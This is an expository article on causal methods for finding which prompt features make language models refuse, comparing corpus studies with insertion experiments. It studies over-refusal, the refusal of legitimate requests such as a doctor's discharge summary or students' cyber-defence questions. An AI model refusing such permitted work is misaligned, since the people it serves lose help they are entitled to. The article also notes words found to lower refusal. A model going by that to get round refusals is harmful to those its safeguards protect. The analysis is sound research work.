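# Finding out which features of a prompt cause a language model to refuse: corpus evidence, insertion experiments and their controls

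## What it means to say that a feature causes refusals

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to another text, the prompt. Developers train most of these models to turn down some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. A refusal is a reply that declines to do what the prompt asks. Because a model usually picks its words partly at random, the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and a full answer on the next. The refusal rate is the share of sampled responses that are refusals, for one prompt or averaged over many. Over-refusal is refusal of a harmless request.

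Suppose a hospital doctor gives a model a toxicology note and asks for a three-line summary for the discharge letter. The note records that a 34-year-old woman arrived unconscious after taking fentanyl and diazepam, with the estimated doses and the naloxone that revived her. The model replies that it cannot help with content about drug overdoses. Something in the prompt caused the refusal. It could have been the word "fentanyl", the topic of overdose, the doses, the hint of self-harm, or the lack of any statement about who is asking. Each of these is a feature, a property of the prompt that a study might identify as a cause.

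Training can make harmless features cause refusals. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out that safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals, and that harmful requests consist largely of harmless material. For example, a request for help breaking into a locked filing cabinet to steal documents becomes a lawful question about getting papers from a filing cabinet once the theft is removed. After training only on harmful requests paired with refusals, a Llama 3 model refused all of these harmless versions, compared with under 4% before. This training was extreme because it never rewarded the model for answering. The result helps explain over-refusal, but it doesn't show which of the candidate features caused the refusal in the doctor's note example.

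### Three claims behind one verb

Researchers often write that a word, a topic or a tone "drives" refusal. The verb can carry three different claims. For the word "fentanyl" they are:

1. Prediction: models refuse prompts that contain the word more often than prompts that lack it.
2. Causation: putting the word into a prompt, or taking it out, would change how often the model refuses that prompt.
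3. Mechanism: the model arrives at its refusal by way of the word, so that something inside the model registers the word and the refusal depends on it.

A corpus analysis, which compares refused and answered prompts as they were found, is enough to support the predictive claim. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from a student cyber-defence competition. Three models refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others. The paper's heading for this result states that such terminology "drives refusals", and the text adds that the models appear to match keywords, which is already a claim about mechanism. The paper later concludes instead that closeness in meaning to harmful content drives refusals, because a classifier given only the keywords and the claims of authorization predicted refusal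 little better than chance, while one given a numerical representation of the whole prompt predicted it well. But predicting refusals well does not show what causes them, so this conclusion goes beyond the evidence, as the first one did.

Even a very large corpus cannot by itself establish that a feature causes refusals. One model might react to the word "fentanyl", while another ignores the word and reacts to descriptions of self-harm, which often appear alongside it in hospital notes. If the two features always occurred together, both models would leave exactly the same record of refusals, and telling them apart would require changing the prompts rather than collecting more notes. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) states the general result that, without causal assumptions, the distribution of observations does not determine what would happen under an intervention.

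In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took 130 harmful prompts that all eight of their open-weight models had answered and appended to each a single harm word unrelated to the request. Refusal rose in every model, by 10 to 49 percentage points. A causal claim can also be true when the predictive one is false. Suppose the word "fentanyl" raises refusal, but doctors who write it also tend to explain why they are asking, which lowers refusal. The two effects could cancel in a corpus, and the word would then not predict refusal.

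Testing the mechanistic claim requires intervening inside the model. A model converts a prompt into long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers look for a direction in them along which refusal varies. They then push the activations along that direction, or remove that direction, and count refusals. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) does this for replies to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, and *EmoRSS* (2026) does it for over-refusal triggered by an emotional tone. Both compare the chosen direction with random ones, because a random push might also disturb the model. In *EmoRSS*, the chosen direction changed refusal more than the random ones did.

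Such a result links refusal to a direction in the model's activations. To link refusal to a feature of the prompt, one must also show that the feature moves the activations in that direction. Zhang and colleagues showed both: added harm words shift the activations along a shared direction, and applying that shift to prompts without those words raised refusal by 4 to 39 points. In the one model they examined in detail, later processing steps produced most of the shift, and the model attended no more to a harm word than to a neutral word in the same place. It can also be hard to find a single component responsible for refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) took the output of one attention head, a component that passes information between positions in the text, from a prompt the model answered and put it into one the model refused. The most effective heads reversed 3 of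 49 over-refusals.

For the doctor none of this matters much. She wants to know what to change in her prompt, and the causal claim covers that.

### The effect of a feature on one prompt

*Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986), following the statistician Donald Rubin, sets out the standard definition of a causal effect, which compares two outcomes for the same thing. A patient has one outcome if she takes a drug and another if she does not. These are her potential outcomes, and the drug's effect on her is the difference between them.

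For refusal the place of the patient goes to a host prompt, the original prompt into which an experimenter puts the feature. Let $p_i(1)$ be the probability that the model refuses host prompt $i$ with the feature, and $p_i(0)$ the probability that it refuses the same prompt without it. The effect on that prompt is

$$\tau_i = p_i(1) - p_i(0)$$

and the average effect over a stated set of $N$ prompts is

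$$\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tau_i .$$

Suppose the model refuses the original toxicology note in 14 of 20 runs, and in 5 of 20 runs when "an opioid" replaces "fentanyl". The estimate of $\tau_i$ is 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45, or 45 percentage points.

The notation leaves out two choices, what "without the feature" means and which prompts to average over. Holland insists that the effect of a cause is always relative to some other cause. In the doctor's note, one can delete "fentanyl", replace it with "an opioid" or replace it with "paracetamol", and these three comparisons may give different answers. If the word raises refusal of one note by 40 points and lowers refusal of another by 40, the average effect is zero even though the word affects both. A feature also can't raise refusal of a prompt that the model always refuses. Zhang and colleagues found increases of 10 to 49 points on prompts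 the models had previously answered, so one should not expect the same increase on other prompts.

For patients, the definition faces what Holland calls the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference: nobody can observe both outcomes on the same unit. The woman in the note either got naloxone that night or did not. Holland contrasts this with a light switch. We can learn what the switch does by flicking it because we assume that the lamp's response does not change over time (temporal stability) and that an earlier trial does not affect a later one (causal transience).

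A language model's parameters stay fixed between runs, and a fresh session carries nothing over from the last one if the product's memory functions are off, so an experimenter can run both versions of the prompt as often as she likes. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) defends this simple procedure as the right general account of what a model might have replied to a different prompt. Other researchers want a counterfactual reply that stays close to the one the model actually gave, and their method requires access to the model's sampling procedure. Someone measuring refusal rates doesn't need to settle this dispute, since both terms of $\tau_i$ are probabilities that repeated runs can estimate. The settings must match across runs because, as Beckers notes, changing a setting such as temperature, which controls randomness, in effect gives a different model.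 A provider who updates the model during an experiment also breaks temporal stability.

In a corpus nobody has run both versions. It supplies $p_i(1)$ for the prompts that happened to contain the word and $p_i(0)$ for the rest. Holland works out the consequence for the simple case in which the feature adds the same $\tau$ to every unit:

$$\text{observed difference} = \tau + \left( \bar p(0)_{\text{with}} - \bar p(0)_{\text{without}} \right)$$

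The bracket is the difference between how often the model would refuse two groups of prompts if the word were absent from both. One group is the prompts that did contain the word, and the other is those that did not. The difference is zero only if the model would refuse both groups equally often without the word. A confounder makes both the feature and refusal more likely, which links them without the feature causing refusal and pushes the bracket away from zero. Among toxicology notes, the severity of the poisoning could be a confounder if severe cases involve fentanyl more often and their notes also contain more about self-harm.

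An experiment on fixed host prompts compares the same prompts with and without the feature, so the result isn't biased by existing differences between prompts that contain the feature and prompts that don't. Each version of the host prompt is an arm of the experiment. A control is an arm that lacks the feature and is, ideally, the same in every other way. Its refusal rate is the baseline for comparison.

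### Changing only one thing

Changing one feature of a prompt always changes others, at least slightly. Replacing "fentanyl" with "paracetamol" in the note also changes the word's length and frequency, and swaps a drug with a large illegal trade for an ordinary household medicine. The course of naloxone no longer makes sense either, since naloxone reverses opioids and paracetamol isn't one.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, describe every such edit as a compound treatment, which combines the intended change with the wording that carries it. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model's answer changed in 14.9% of them. That figure alone does not show that the model is sensitive to gender, because paraphrasing one sentence and leaving gender alone changed 14.1% of the answers, and the difference was not statistically significant.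 These figures are for medical answers and do not carry over to refusal. Rewording had little effect in Zhang and colleagues' refusal experiments, where swapping an inert word for a synonym changed the refusal rate by at most 2 points, compared with 3 to 28 points for a suspect word. Insertion experiments need comparison texts, whether random, neutral or inert, because the effect of wording has to be measured separately.

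Campbell and colleagues had prompts rewritten to remove claims of authorization, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. In the example they print, the rewrite also changes "creds" to "credentials" and "train our cyber athletes" to "enhance our skills". They report no control rewrite that tidied the prose but kept the claims of authorization, so we don't know how much of the fall came from removing those claims.

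An edit can also change what the model assumes about things the prompt doesn't mention. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, had a model play a shopper and varied the price of 40 grocery products. When they asked the model what the shopper had paid last time, or what a rival product cost, its answers rose with the stated price. The simulated demand curve was an inverted U, while a survey of about 1,000 people gave the usual downward slope. Adding a drug name to a prompt may likewise change what the model assumes about who is asking and why. That change is part of the effect if the claim is that mentioning fentanyl raises refusal by whatever route, but it is a rival explanation if the claim is about the word itself.

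Writing "the reader is a physician" into every arm would fix the background, but Gui and Toubia found that details spelled out in the prompt become artificially prominent and make the test prompts less like the ones people really write. Another option is to correct for differences statistically afterwards. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, alter texts by steering a model's internal features. They acknowledge that such edits are rarely "surgical", so they adjust for the other differences between texts. But a representation rich enough to capture all those differences can also be used to identify which version a text is, which leaves no comparable pairs. They therefore have to remove the feature from the representation before adjusting.

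### When the wrong feature gets the blame

Suppose a developer notices that the word "fentanyl" predicts refusal and trains the model to answer thousands of harmless requests that contain it. If the description of self-harm caused the refusal, the model will still refuse the toxicology note. It may also be more likely to answer harmful requests about fentanyl.

Even careful guesses about which words lower refusal are unreliable. Zhang and colleagues picked 24 words that seemed likely to lower refusal, from classes such as authorization, education and professional use. No class lowered it, and words that suggest containment raised it by 7.5 points. A scan of the whole vocabulary found words that did lower refusal, such as "poetic" and "whimsical".

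Xue and colleagues come closest to testing the developer's mistake directly. They trained three older open models to refuse harmful requests and mixed in harmless requests with answers to limit over-refusal. With about 22,000 general-purpose examples in the mix, the models refused at least 98% of a benchmark of harmless prompts that look dangerous. With 248 examples built from the harmless parts of the harmful training requests, they refused 52 to 59%. The parallel is loose, because the general examples missed the relevant features more than they targeted a wrong one, and because the study counted refusals by keyword search. The 248 examples also didn't fully correct the over-refusal, since the models had refused only 5 to 17% of the same prompts before any of this training. On one benchmark of harmful requests, models trained with the 248 examples let through 4 to 17 percentage points more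 than those trained with the general ones.

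## What a corpus of refused prompts can show

In a corpus analysis of refusal, a researcher collects prompts and a model's replies, labels each reply as a refusal or an answer, and marks which features of interest each prompt has. She then compares refusal rates between prompts with and without a feature, or fits a statistical model that predicts refusal from the features.

### From chat logs to a list of suspect words

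Refusals are rare in ordinary chat logs. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) puts them at about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS, a public collection of conversations with many different models, and under 1% in WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. A random sample would therefore contain few refusals, so researchers tend to seek out prompts that models are likely to refuse. Their selection then largely determines the refusal rate. For example, *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) reports at least one refusal in 30.7% of 450 WildChat conversations, but that sample over-represented conversations in which the model had not simply supplied a program, and the count included statements such as "I don't have access to".

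*I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Reuter and Schulze, 2023) was one of the first attempts to predict which prompts ChatGPT would refuse. Of its 1,706 prompts, 985 came from a set of Quora questions, some sincere and some meant to shock or offend. Another 700 came from eight templates about American political figures, ranging from a poem in praise of the person to a poem about murdering them. The last 21 came from a newspaper article that accused ChatGPT of bias.

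Reuter and Schulze planned to sort ChatGPT's replies into refusals and answers, but after reading more than 2,000 of them they had eight categories. Besides refusing outright, ChatGPT sometimes answered a related but more acceptable question, contradicted an assumption in the prompt, or disavowed the answer it went on to give. The researchers counted all of these as refusals. Only 346 of the 646 refusals were outright, so counting only those would have cut the refusal rate nearly in half.

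Labellers also have to decide how to label replies in which a model declines because it is unable to help. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) sorts refusals into 16 categories and separates requests that a model should not fulfil from those it cannot. If a corpus mixes the two, the word "yesterday" might predict refusal only because the model has no access to recent news.

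To mark features, a researcher needs a rule that gives each text a label. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, call this rule the codebook function. It can be a word list, instructions for human readers or the output of an algorithm, and they stress that no single codebook is correct for every question. Causal claims require what they call sufficiency, which means that texts with the same label get the same response on average. Their example is a candidate's biography labelled by whether it mentions military service. If one version adds that the candidate was dishonourably discharged, readers will react to the discharge, which the label doesn't record.

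Reuter and Schulze used an algorithm to find the features that predict refusal. They first trained a classifier to recognise refusals from ChatGPT's replies, which it did with 96.5% accuracy, and used it to label the replies to 10,000 more Quora questions. They trained a second classifier to predict from the question alone whether ChatGPT would refuse, and it was right on 76% of the hand-labelled Quora questions. This is a modest improvement on always guessing "answered", which would have been right about 69% of the time, because ChatGPT had answered 93% of the roughly 400 sincere questions and 53% of the roughly 600 insincere ones.

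In a simpler classifier, a logistic regression on short word sequences, "Trump", "stupid" and plural names of groups such as "girls" and "muslims" were among the strongest predictors of refusal, while "what are" predicted an answer. A word can also become a strong predictor because of how the prompts were collected. In the data on political figures, "murdering" and "statue" received large weights because the prompts were built from so few templates, so the researchers left those prompts out of the second classifier's training.

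They wrote that ChatGPT might be inclined to refuse questions about controversial figures, or that such figures might attract the kind of question it refuses anyway. Their data could not distinguish between these two explanations of the list.

### A word that predicts refusal without causing it

An invented corpus shows how large a misleading gap can be. Suppose a security team has sent a model 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are requests for help writing a tool and 900 are questions about log files. The model refuses 40% of the tool-writing requests and 5% of the log questions, and the word "exploit" makes no difference to either rate.

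| Task | Prompts with "exploit" | Refusals | Prompts without "exploit" | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-writing | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Log questions | 40 | 2 (5%) | 860 | 43 (5%) |
| All prompts | 120 | 34 (28.3%) | 880 | 51 (5.8%) |

Deleting "exploit" from all 120 prompts would not lower the refusal rate, even though the bottom row shows that the model refuses prompts with the word almost five times as often as prompts without it. A significance test would confirm this gap, but it only rules out chance as the explanation.

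The gap comes from the task, since two thirds of the prompts with the word are tool-writing requests, compared with about 2% of those without it. In Holland's equation, the effect $\tau$ is zero, and the bracket, the difference that would exist between the two groups even without the word, accounts for all 22.5 points.

### The cyber-defence prompts

The study by Campbell and colleagues has the same structure. Each of its 2,390 conversations consists of one prompt and one reply. The prompts came from student teams defending live computer systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The replies came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers counted 291 of them, or 12.2%, as refusals. They defined attack vocabulary as 11 words: exploit, payload, shell, bypass, crack, brute, dump, pivot, c2, obfuscate and evasion. The models refused 30.5%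 of prompts that contained such a word and 11.2% of those that didn't, a ratio of 2.72.

The prompts without these words are the rest of the collection, which covers very different tasks, yet the paper describes them as "semantically equivalent" to the prompts with the words. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a system's settings more secure), 34.3% of those about malware analysis and none of those about log analysis. Campbell and colleagues note that log analysis shares little vocabulary with attacks. Task and vocabulary therefore vary together, as in the invented corpus, and the paper reports no keyword comparison within a single task.

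#### Working back to the counts

The paper gives percentages for these comparisons without the number of prompts behind them, but the numbers can be reconstructed. The following counts are a reconstruction and do not appear in the paper. If $n$ prompts contained a keyword, then

$$0.305\,n + 0.112\,(2390 - n) = 291,$$

which puts $n$ at about 120. The only whole numbers that reproduce both rounded percentages are 118 prompts with a keyword, of which the models refused 36. These numbers also come very close to the test statistic in the paper.

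So 255 of the 291 refusals, or 88%, were of prompts that contained none of the 11 words. If the whole difference between the two groups were causal, the share of refusals due to the words would be

$$\frac{n_1\,(r_1 - r_0)}{R} = \frac{118 \times (0.305 - 0.112)}{291} \approx \frac{23}{291} \approx 8\%,$$

where $n_1$ is the number of prompts with a keyword, $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the refusal rates with and without one, and $R$ is the total number of refusals. Confounding could also hide part of an effect, so the true share might be higher. It cannot exceed 36 of 291, or 12%, because a word cannot cause the refusal of a prompt that doesn't contain it. One of the paper's main conclusions is that offensive vocabulary, rather than intent, drives refusals. For at least 88% of the refusals, these 11 words can't be the reason. A longer list might account for more.

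The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorization and 11.6% of those that did not. They refused 50.0% of prompts that contained both a keyword and a mention of authorization, the highest rate in the study, compared with 28.7% of those with a keyword alone. The paper calls authorization a "risk amplifier" on this basis. In the reconstruction, however, the 50.0% is 5 refusals out of 10 prompts. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 81%, so the true rate could easily be below 28.7%.

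In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a post for his employer's website, Campbell (2026) writes that the keyword effect held even when users explicitly said they were defenders. That statement seems to rest on those ten prompts. He also says authorization language amplifies the effect of attack vocabulary, which treats the association as causal.

A simpler explanation for the authorization result is that students may have mentioned their authorization mainly when they knew a request looked dangerous. The danger of the request could then account for both the mention and the refusal. The codebook also counts phrases such as "our network" and "our system" as signals of authorization, but a student who writes "our network" may not be claiming permission for anything.

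#### Which model received which prompt

Claude refused 19.5% of its prompts, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The paper does not explain how prompts were divided among the models. If Claude received more of the prompts with attack vocabulary, part of the keyword gap would be a difference between models. Not every prompt can have gone to all three models, because the number of conversations, 2,390, is not divisible by three. An uneven split is unlikely to explain the whole keyword gap, since even Claude's overall rate is well below 30.5%, but differences between tasks could.

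It is also unclear how many independent observations the corpus contains. The paper's significance tests treat every prompt as independent, but a student who gets a refusal may send nearly the same prompt again, and students on one team work on the same systems. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* reports a difference in refusal between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that was just significant when conversations were treated as independent ($p = 0.049$), but not when conversations from the same IP address were grouped ($p = 0.079$). The keyword gap is much larger and would probably survive such a correction, but the authorization result is less secure.

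#### What the predictors add

Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict refusal from different sets of features. They scored each by its AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Keywords and authorization signals together scored 0.572, the task category 0.569 and the identity of the model 0.623. An embedding, which represents the whole prompt as a list of numbers, scored 0.827.

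The paper rules out simple keyword matching based on these scores, but the keywords are too rare for their low score to support that conclusion. Even if a keyword had triggered refusal in all 118 prompts that contain one, and the models had treated the rest as they did, the AUC for keywords would be only about 0.66, because most refusals would still come from prompts without one. The high score for embeddings doesn't identify a cause either, since an embedding reflects the keywords along with the topic, length, tone and much else.

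#### How well the labels match human judgement

The researchers detected refusals by searching replies for set phrases. To check this method, three of them read 200 replies and decided by majority vote which were refusals. The search matched the vote on 80% of replies, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement). The search flagged 50% of the replies as refusals, whereas the readers found 35%. These figures imply that, by the readers' judgement, 35 of the 100 flagged replies were not refusals and the search missed 5 refusals.

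The paper describes the 200 replies as a random sample, but the search flagged only 12.2% of the full collection, so the sample must have been enriched in some way. The search phrase "potentially malicious" could easily appear in a full answer about malware, and such false matches would widen the keyword gap.

#### The rewrite test

The researchers also used a model to rewrite refused prompts. An appendix says the aim was to show that keywords cause refusals by removing them, but the printed instruction is to remove signals of authorization and keep any offensive terminology. The paper reports no results for prompts with the keywords removed, so the corpus is its only evidence that vocabulary causes refusals.

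The fall from 21.8% to 13.7% therefore concerns authorization. The test lacks a control rewrite that keeps the signal. It also has a selection problem, because both the paper and Campbell's post describe the rewritten prompts as ones the models had refused. A set of only refused prompts would start at 100%, so the 21.8% presumably covers every prompt with an authorization signal, with those already answered counted as answered. If so, the rate could not rise, because only refused prompts were rewritten.

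Some of the fall would happen without any rewriting. The model refuses the toxicology note in 14 of 20 runs, so a researcher who picks it because of one refusal and resends it unchanged has a 30% chance of getting an answer. In the cyber-defence study, about 37% of the refused prompts, or roughly ten, got an answer the second time. If the models had, on average, a 63% chance of refusing each of the originally refused prompts, resending them word for word would have produced the same result. The researchers could have checked this by resending the originals.

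### Adjusting for the rest of the prompt

A researcher who has only a corpus can try to remove confounding by comparing prompts that are alike in other respects. The simplest method is stratification. She sorts the prompts into groups, or strata, compares refusal with and without the feature inside each stratum, and averages the differences:

$$\hat\tau = \sum_s w_s\,(r_{1s} - r_{0s}),$$

where $r_{1s}$ and $r_{0s}$ are the refusal rates in stratum $s$ with and without the feature, and $w_s$ is the share of prompts in that stratum. In the invented corpus the strata are the two tasks. The difference is 40% minus 40% in one and 5% minus 5% in the other, so the estimate is zero, which is correct.

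Stratification works only if the strata capture the confounder and each contains prompts with and without the keyword. With eight tasks and three models, the cyber-defence corpus would have 24 strata and only about five keyword prompts in each. The task labels are also a problem, because the researchers went through a list of tasks in order and assigned each prompt to the first one whose search pattern it matched. The pattern for vulnerability assessment includes "exploit", and log analysis comes last on the list. A student's question about exploit attempts in a log file would count as vulnerability assessment, or as malware analysis if it matched that pattern too. No prompt labelled as log analysis can contain "exploit", so nobody could measure the word's effect within that task.

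Regression handles many features at once. A logistic regression for the invented corpus would be

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b \cdot \text{word} + c \cdot \text{task},$$

where $p$ is the probability of refusal, "word" is 1 if the prompt contains "exploit" and "task" is 1 for tool-writing. Fitted to the table above, it gives $b = 0$. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) uses logistic regression, together with a separate measure of sensitivity, to divide responsibility for false refusals among the persona a model plays, the wording of the prompt and the model itself.

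Regression is easy to misuse because it can produce an estimate even where the data contain no comparison. Suppose all 100 tool-writing prompts had contained "exploit" and none of the log questions had. The model would refuse 40% of the tool-writing prompts and 5% of the log questions. One could attribute the difference to the word, to the task, or to any mix of the two, and fit the data equally well. Any estimate the software reported for the word's effect would come from its default assumptions.

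#### Why adjusting for the whole text fails

The confounders in real prompts are hard to list because they could be anything from tone to the amount of technical detail. One option is to adjust for everything in the text using embeddings. *Text and Causal Inference* (2020) reviews such methods and identifies their main assumption, which is that the confounders can be measured from the text.

This assumption is unusually plausible for refusal. A fixed model in a fresh conversation responds only to the prompt, the developer's hidden instructions and the settings, whereas a human reader is also influenced by moods and memories. If the hidden instructions and settings stay the same, everything that could confound the comparison is in the prompt.

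Unfortunately the feature is in the prompt too. Adjustment requires overlap, which means that for every value of whatever one adjusts for, some prompts have the feature and others lack it:

$$0 < \Pr(T = 1 \mid X) < 1,$$

where $T$ is 1 if the prompt has the feature and $X$ is what the researcher adjusts for. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, point out that when $X$ is the whole text, this probability is always exactly 0 or 1. Once you know every word of a prompt, you know whether it contains "exploit". A cruder representation restores some overlap but also discards some confounders, which is the trade-off that Feldman and colleagues describe.

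Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) quantify the problem in *The Confounder Trap*. A text's propensity is the estimated chance that it has the feature, given its representation. Texts with a propensity near 0 or 1 have almost no counterparts to compare them with. If the best possible classifier using the representation would misjudge the feature in a share $R_b$ of texts, at most a share $R_b/\alpha$ of texts have a propensity between $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. For example, if a classifier can tell from an embedding with 99% accuracy whether a prompt contains "exploit", at most 0.01/0.1, or 10%, of the prompts have a propensity between 0.1 and 0.9.

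Their simulations gave worse results. They used real Amazon reviews, defined the feature by lists of positive and negative words, and generated the outcomes themselves so they knew the true effect. When they applied Gui and Veitch's method to the full text, only 2% to 6% of reviews had a propensity between 0.1 and 0.9.

#### Partial remedies

Gui and Veitch's method reduces each text to two numbers, a language model's predictions of the outcome with the feature and without it, and the researcher adjusts for this pair. For refusal, the pair would be the predicted chance of refusal if the prompt contained the word and if it did not. The pair should keep information that matters for the outcome and drop information that only reveals whether the feature is present. The method requires that enough variation in the feature remains after this reduction, and that readers always perceive the feature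 as the writer intended it. In Gui and Veitch's own tests, the method reduced bias substantially compared with a simpler approach. In the Amazon simulations it was unstable, and in some settings it did no better than an unadjusted comparison.

Neubrander and colleagues instead propose masking the words that define the feature, replacing them with a blank before training the embedding model so that it cannot learn to rely on them. With masking, 87% to 98% of the reviews had usable propensities. In one setting with strong confounding, the average error in the estimated effect was 0.23 without adjustment and 0.10 with masking, so more than 40% of the bias remained. They also tested a method that erases all information about the feature from the representation. It restored overlap but gave the same estimate as no adjustment, because a confounder by definition helps to predict the feature and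 is erased along with it.

Masking cannot help when the feature nearly determines the rest of the text. Deleting "fentanyl" from the doctor's toxicology note still leaves the naloxone, which points to an opioid. Hospital notes that describe an opioid overdose in the same detail without naming any opioid are probably very rare, so the corpus has almost nothing to compare the note with, however the text is represented. Masking also requires a list of the words that make up the feature, which is easy to write for "exploit" but hard for an anxious tone.

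#### When a log does contain fair comparisons

Adjustment is more convincing when the factor under study is not part of the prompt. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, asked whether users are less likely to send another message after a refusal. Because models sample their replies, the same model sometimes refuses one prompt and answers a nearly identical one. The logs therefore contain pairs of closely matched prompts, some of them exact duplicates, in which only one was refused. In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and conversation source that allowed precise estimates, a refusal reduced the share of users who wrote again by 3 to 17 percentage points.

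Even with this advantage, Kireyev set aside six other combinations because they offered too few usable comparisons. One Llama 2 model had refused 68% of the risky prompts, which left too few answered ones. Kireyev also calculated how much a hidden factor would have to change the odds of refusal between matched prompts to overturn each result, and any corpus study could do the same.

The sampler produces these pairs by varying the reply. It doesn't affect which words users write, so a log has no similar source of chance variation for studying "exploit" or "fentanyl". The ideal pair for that would be two prompts identical except for the word, but users seldom write such pairs.

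### What the corpus is still good for

A corpus shows how often a feature occurs in real use, which an insertion experiment cannot. In the reconstruction, about 5% of the competition prompts contained one of the 11 words. If an experiment on similar prompts showed that such a word raises refusal by 20 percentage points, the words would add about one point to the competition's overall refusal rate. Likewise, converting the increases that Zhang and colleagues measured into a number of real refusals requires knowing how often people write such words in such prompts. That frequency will differ between populations, since hospital doctors write "fentanyl" far more often than students in a cyber-defence competition do.

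A corpus can also suggest which features to test, but some features will appear related to refusal by chance. If a researcher checks 5,000 word sequences that have no connection with refusal, about 250 will appear significant at the 5% level. To guard against this, Egami and colleagues recommend dividing the documents at random, by default into two halves. The researcher explores one half freely to settle on a codebook, then uses the other half once to estimate the result. In a corpus of refusals, this protects against chance findings but not against confounding, because a confounded word, such as "exploit" in the invented corpus, would be associated with refusal in both halves.

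Researchers can test a hypothesis that the corpus suggests by comparing prompts that differ only in the suspected feature. In Reuter and Schulze's data, ChatGPT refused a request for a joke about women and complied with the same request about men. With one reply to each, chance could explain the difference, and Reuter and Schulze suggest that future researchers send every prompt several times. Because the two requests differ in a single word, repeated runs would measure the effect of that change on this request. A researcher could test "trump" the same way, by putting different politicians' names into the same set of questions.

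## Inserting text to test for a cause

An insertion experiment adds chosen text to a set of prompts and compares how often the model refuses them with and without it. A corpus rarely contains pairs of prompts that differ only in that text, so the researcher writes them.

### The procedure

1. Choose the host prompts. They should resemble the prompts that the claim is about, and the model should refuse at least some of them some of the time.
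2. Choose the text to insert. It is safer to use several texts that carry the feature, because any one text has peculiarities of its own.
3. Fix the position, since the same word can have a larger effect at the end of a prompt than in the middle.
4. Run both versions of every host prompt several times, each time in a fresh session, with the same model version, hidden instructions, temperature and length limit.
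5. For each host prompt, subtract the refusal rate without the text from the rate with it, then average the differences.

The result is an estimate of $\tau$, the average effect of the text on these host prompts.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether naming fentanyl makes a model refuse to summarise hospital notes. She takes four notes that mention "an opioid", adds "(fentanyl)" after those words, and runs each version 20 times. The results below are invented.

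| Note | Refusals without "(fentanyl)" | Refusals with "(fentanyl)" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain relief after surgery | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 points |
| Accidental overdose | 2 of 20 | 6 of 20 | +20 points |
| Overdose, cause unclear | 9 of 20 | 16 of 20 | +35 points |
| Overdose with a suicide note | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 points |

The average difference is about 14 points. Every note appears in both arms, so case severity, which could confound a corpus of such notes, is the same in both, and the bracketed term in Holland's equation is zero. The researcher doesn't have to list or measure the confounders.

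If there are many texts to test, running every host prompt in every arm may take too much compute. The researcher can instead assign the texts to host prompts at random. The groups will then contain different prompts, but any differences between the groups' prompts will be due to chance.

Assignment removes the differences between host prompts, but not those that come from inserting any text at all, such as the extra length or the interruption to the sentence.

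### Adding, deleting and replacing

Researchers can also delete or replace the feature in prompts that contain it and analyse the pairs in the same way, but these edits test different things.

Insertion tests whether a feature would make the model refuse prompts that lack it, and deletion tests whether the model's refusals of prompts that already have the feature depend on it. The results can differ when a prompt has more than one feature that causes refusal. For example, if a model refuses any note that names fentanyl or describes self-harm, adding "fentanyl" to a note with neither feature raises the refusal rate from 0% to 100%. Deleting the word from the doctor's toxicology note changes nothing, because the note still describes self-harm. The doctor needs the deletion result, but a hospital that is about to start naming drugs in all its notes needs the insertion result.

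The two edits also apply to different prompts. Campbell and colleagues removed claims of authorization from requests whose writers had chosen to make them. Adding the claim to the other requests in the competition could have a different effect, even if both experiments were flawless.

Deletion can easily remove part of the request. Zhang and colleagues deleted short phrases from 57 harmless prompts, and refusal fell by 4 to 50 points depending on the model. They had GPT-6 Luna, which had no part in the editing, check whether prompts edited this way still made the same request, and at most 13% did by its judgment.

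Replacing a word shows which of two wordings the model refuses more often. The sentence stays grammatical and about as long as before, but the result depends on the substitute. Zhang and colleagues replaced a suspect word in harmless prompts, aiming to preserve the meaning, and refusal fell by 3 to 28 points. GPT-6 Luna judged that 61% of the replacements preserved the meaning, and Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that 79% did. Among the replacements that both models accepted, refusal fell by 2 to 16 points, so some of the original effect may have come from changes in what the prompts asked for.

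Larger rewrites are even harder to interpret. Xue and colleagues reworded their harmless requests in three steps, each further from the harmful original. One model, trained on a mixture of refusals and ordinary answers, refused 71% of the requests both before rewording and after a light paraphrase, but 45% after the last step. In their printed example, the last step removes the mention of a filing cabinet and changes "Explain the steps" to "Discuss how". The result supports their claim that overall similarity to the training data matters, but it can't show which change lowered the refusal rate.

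### One harm word in 321 prompts

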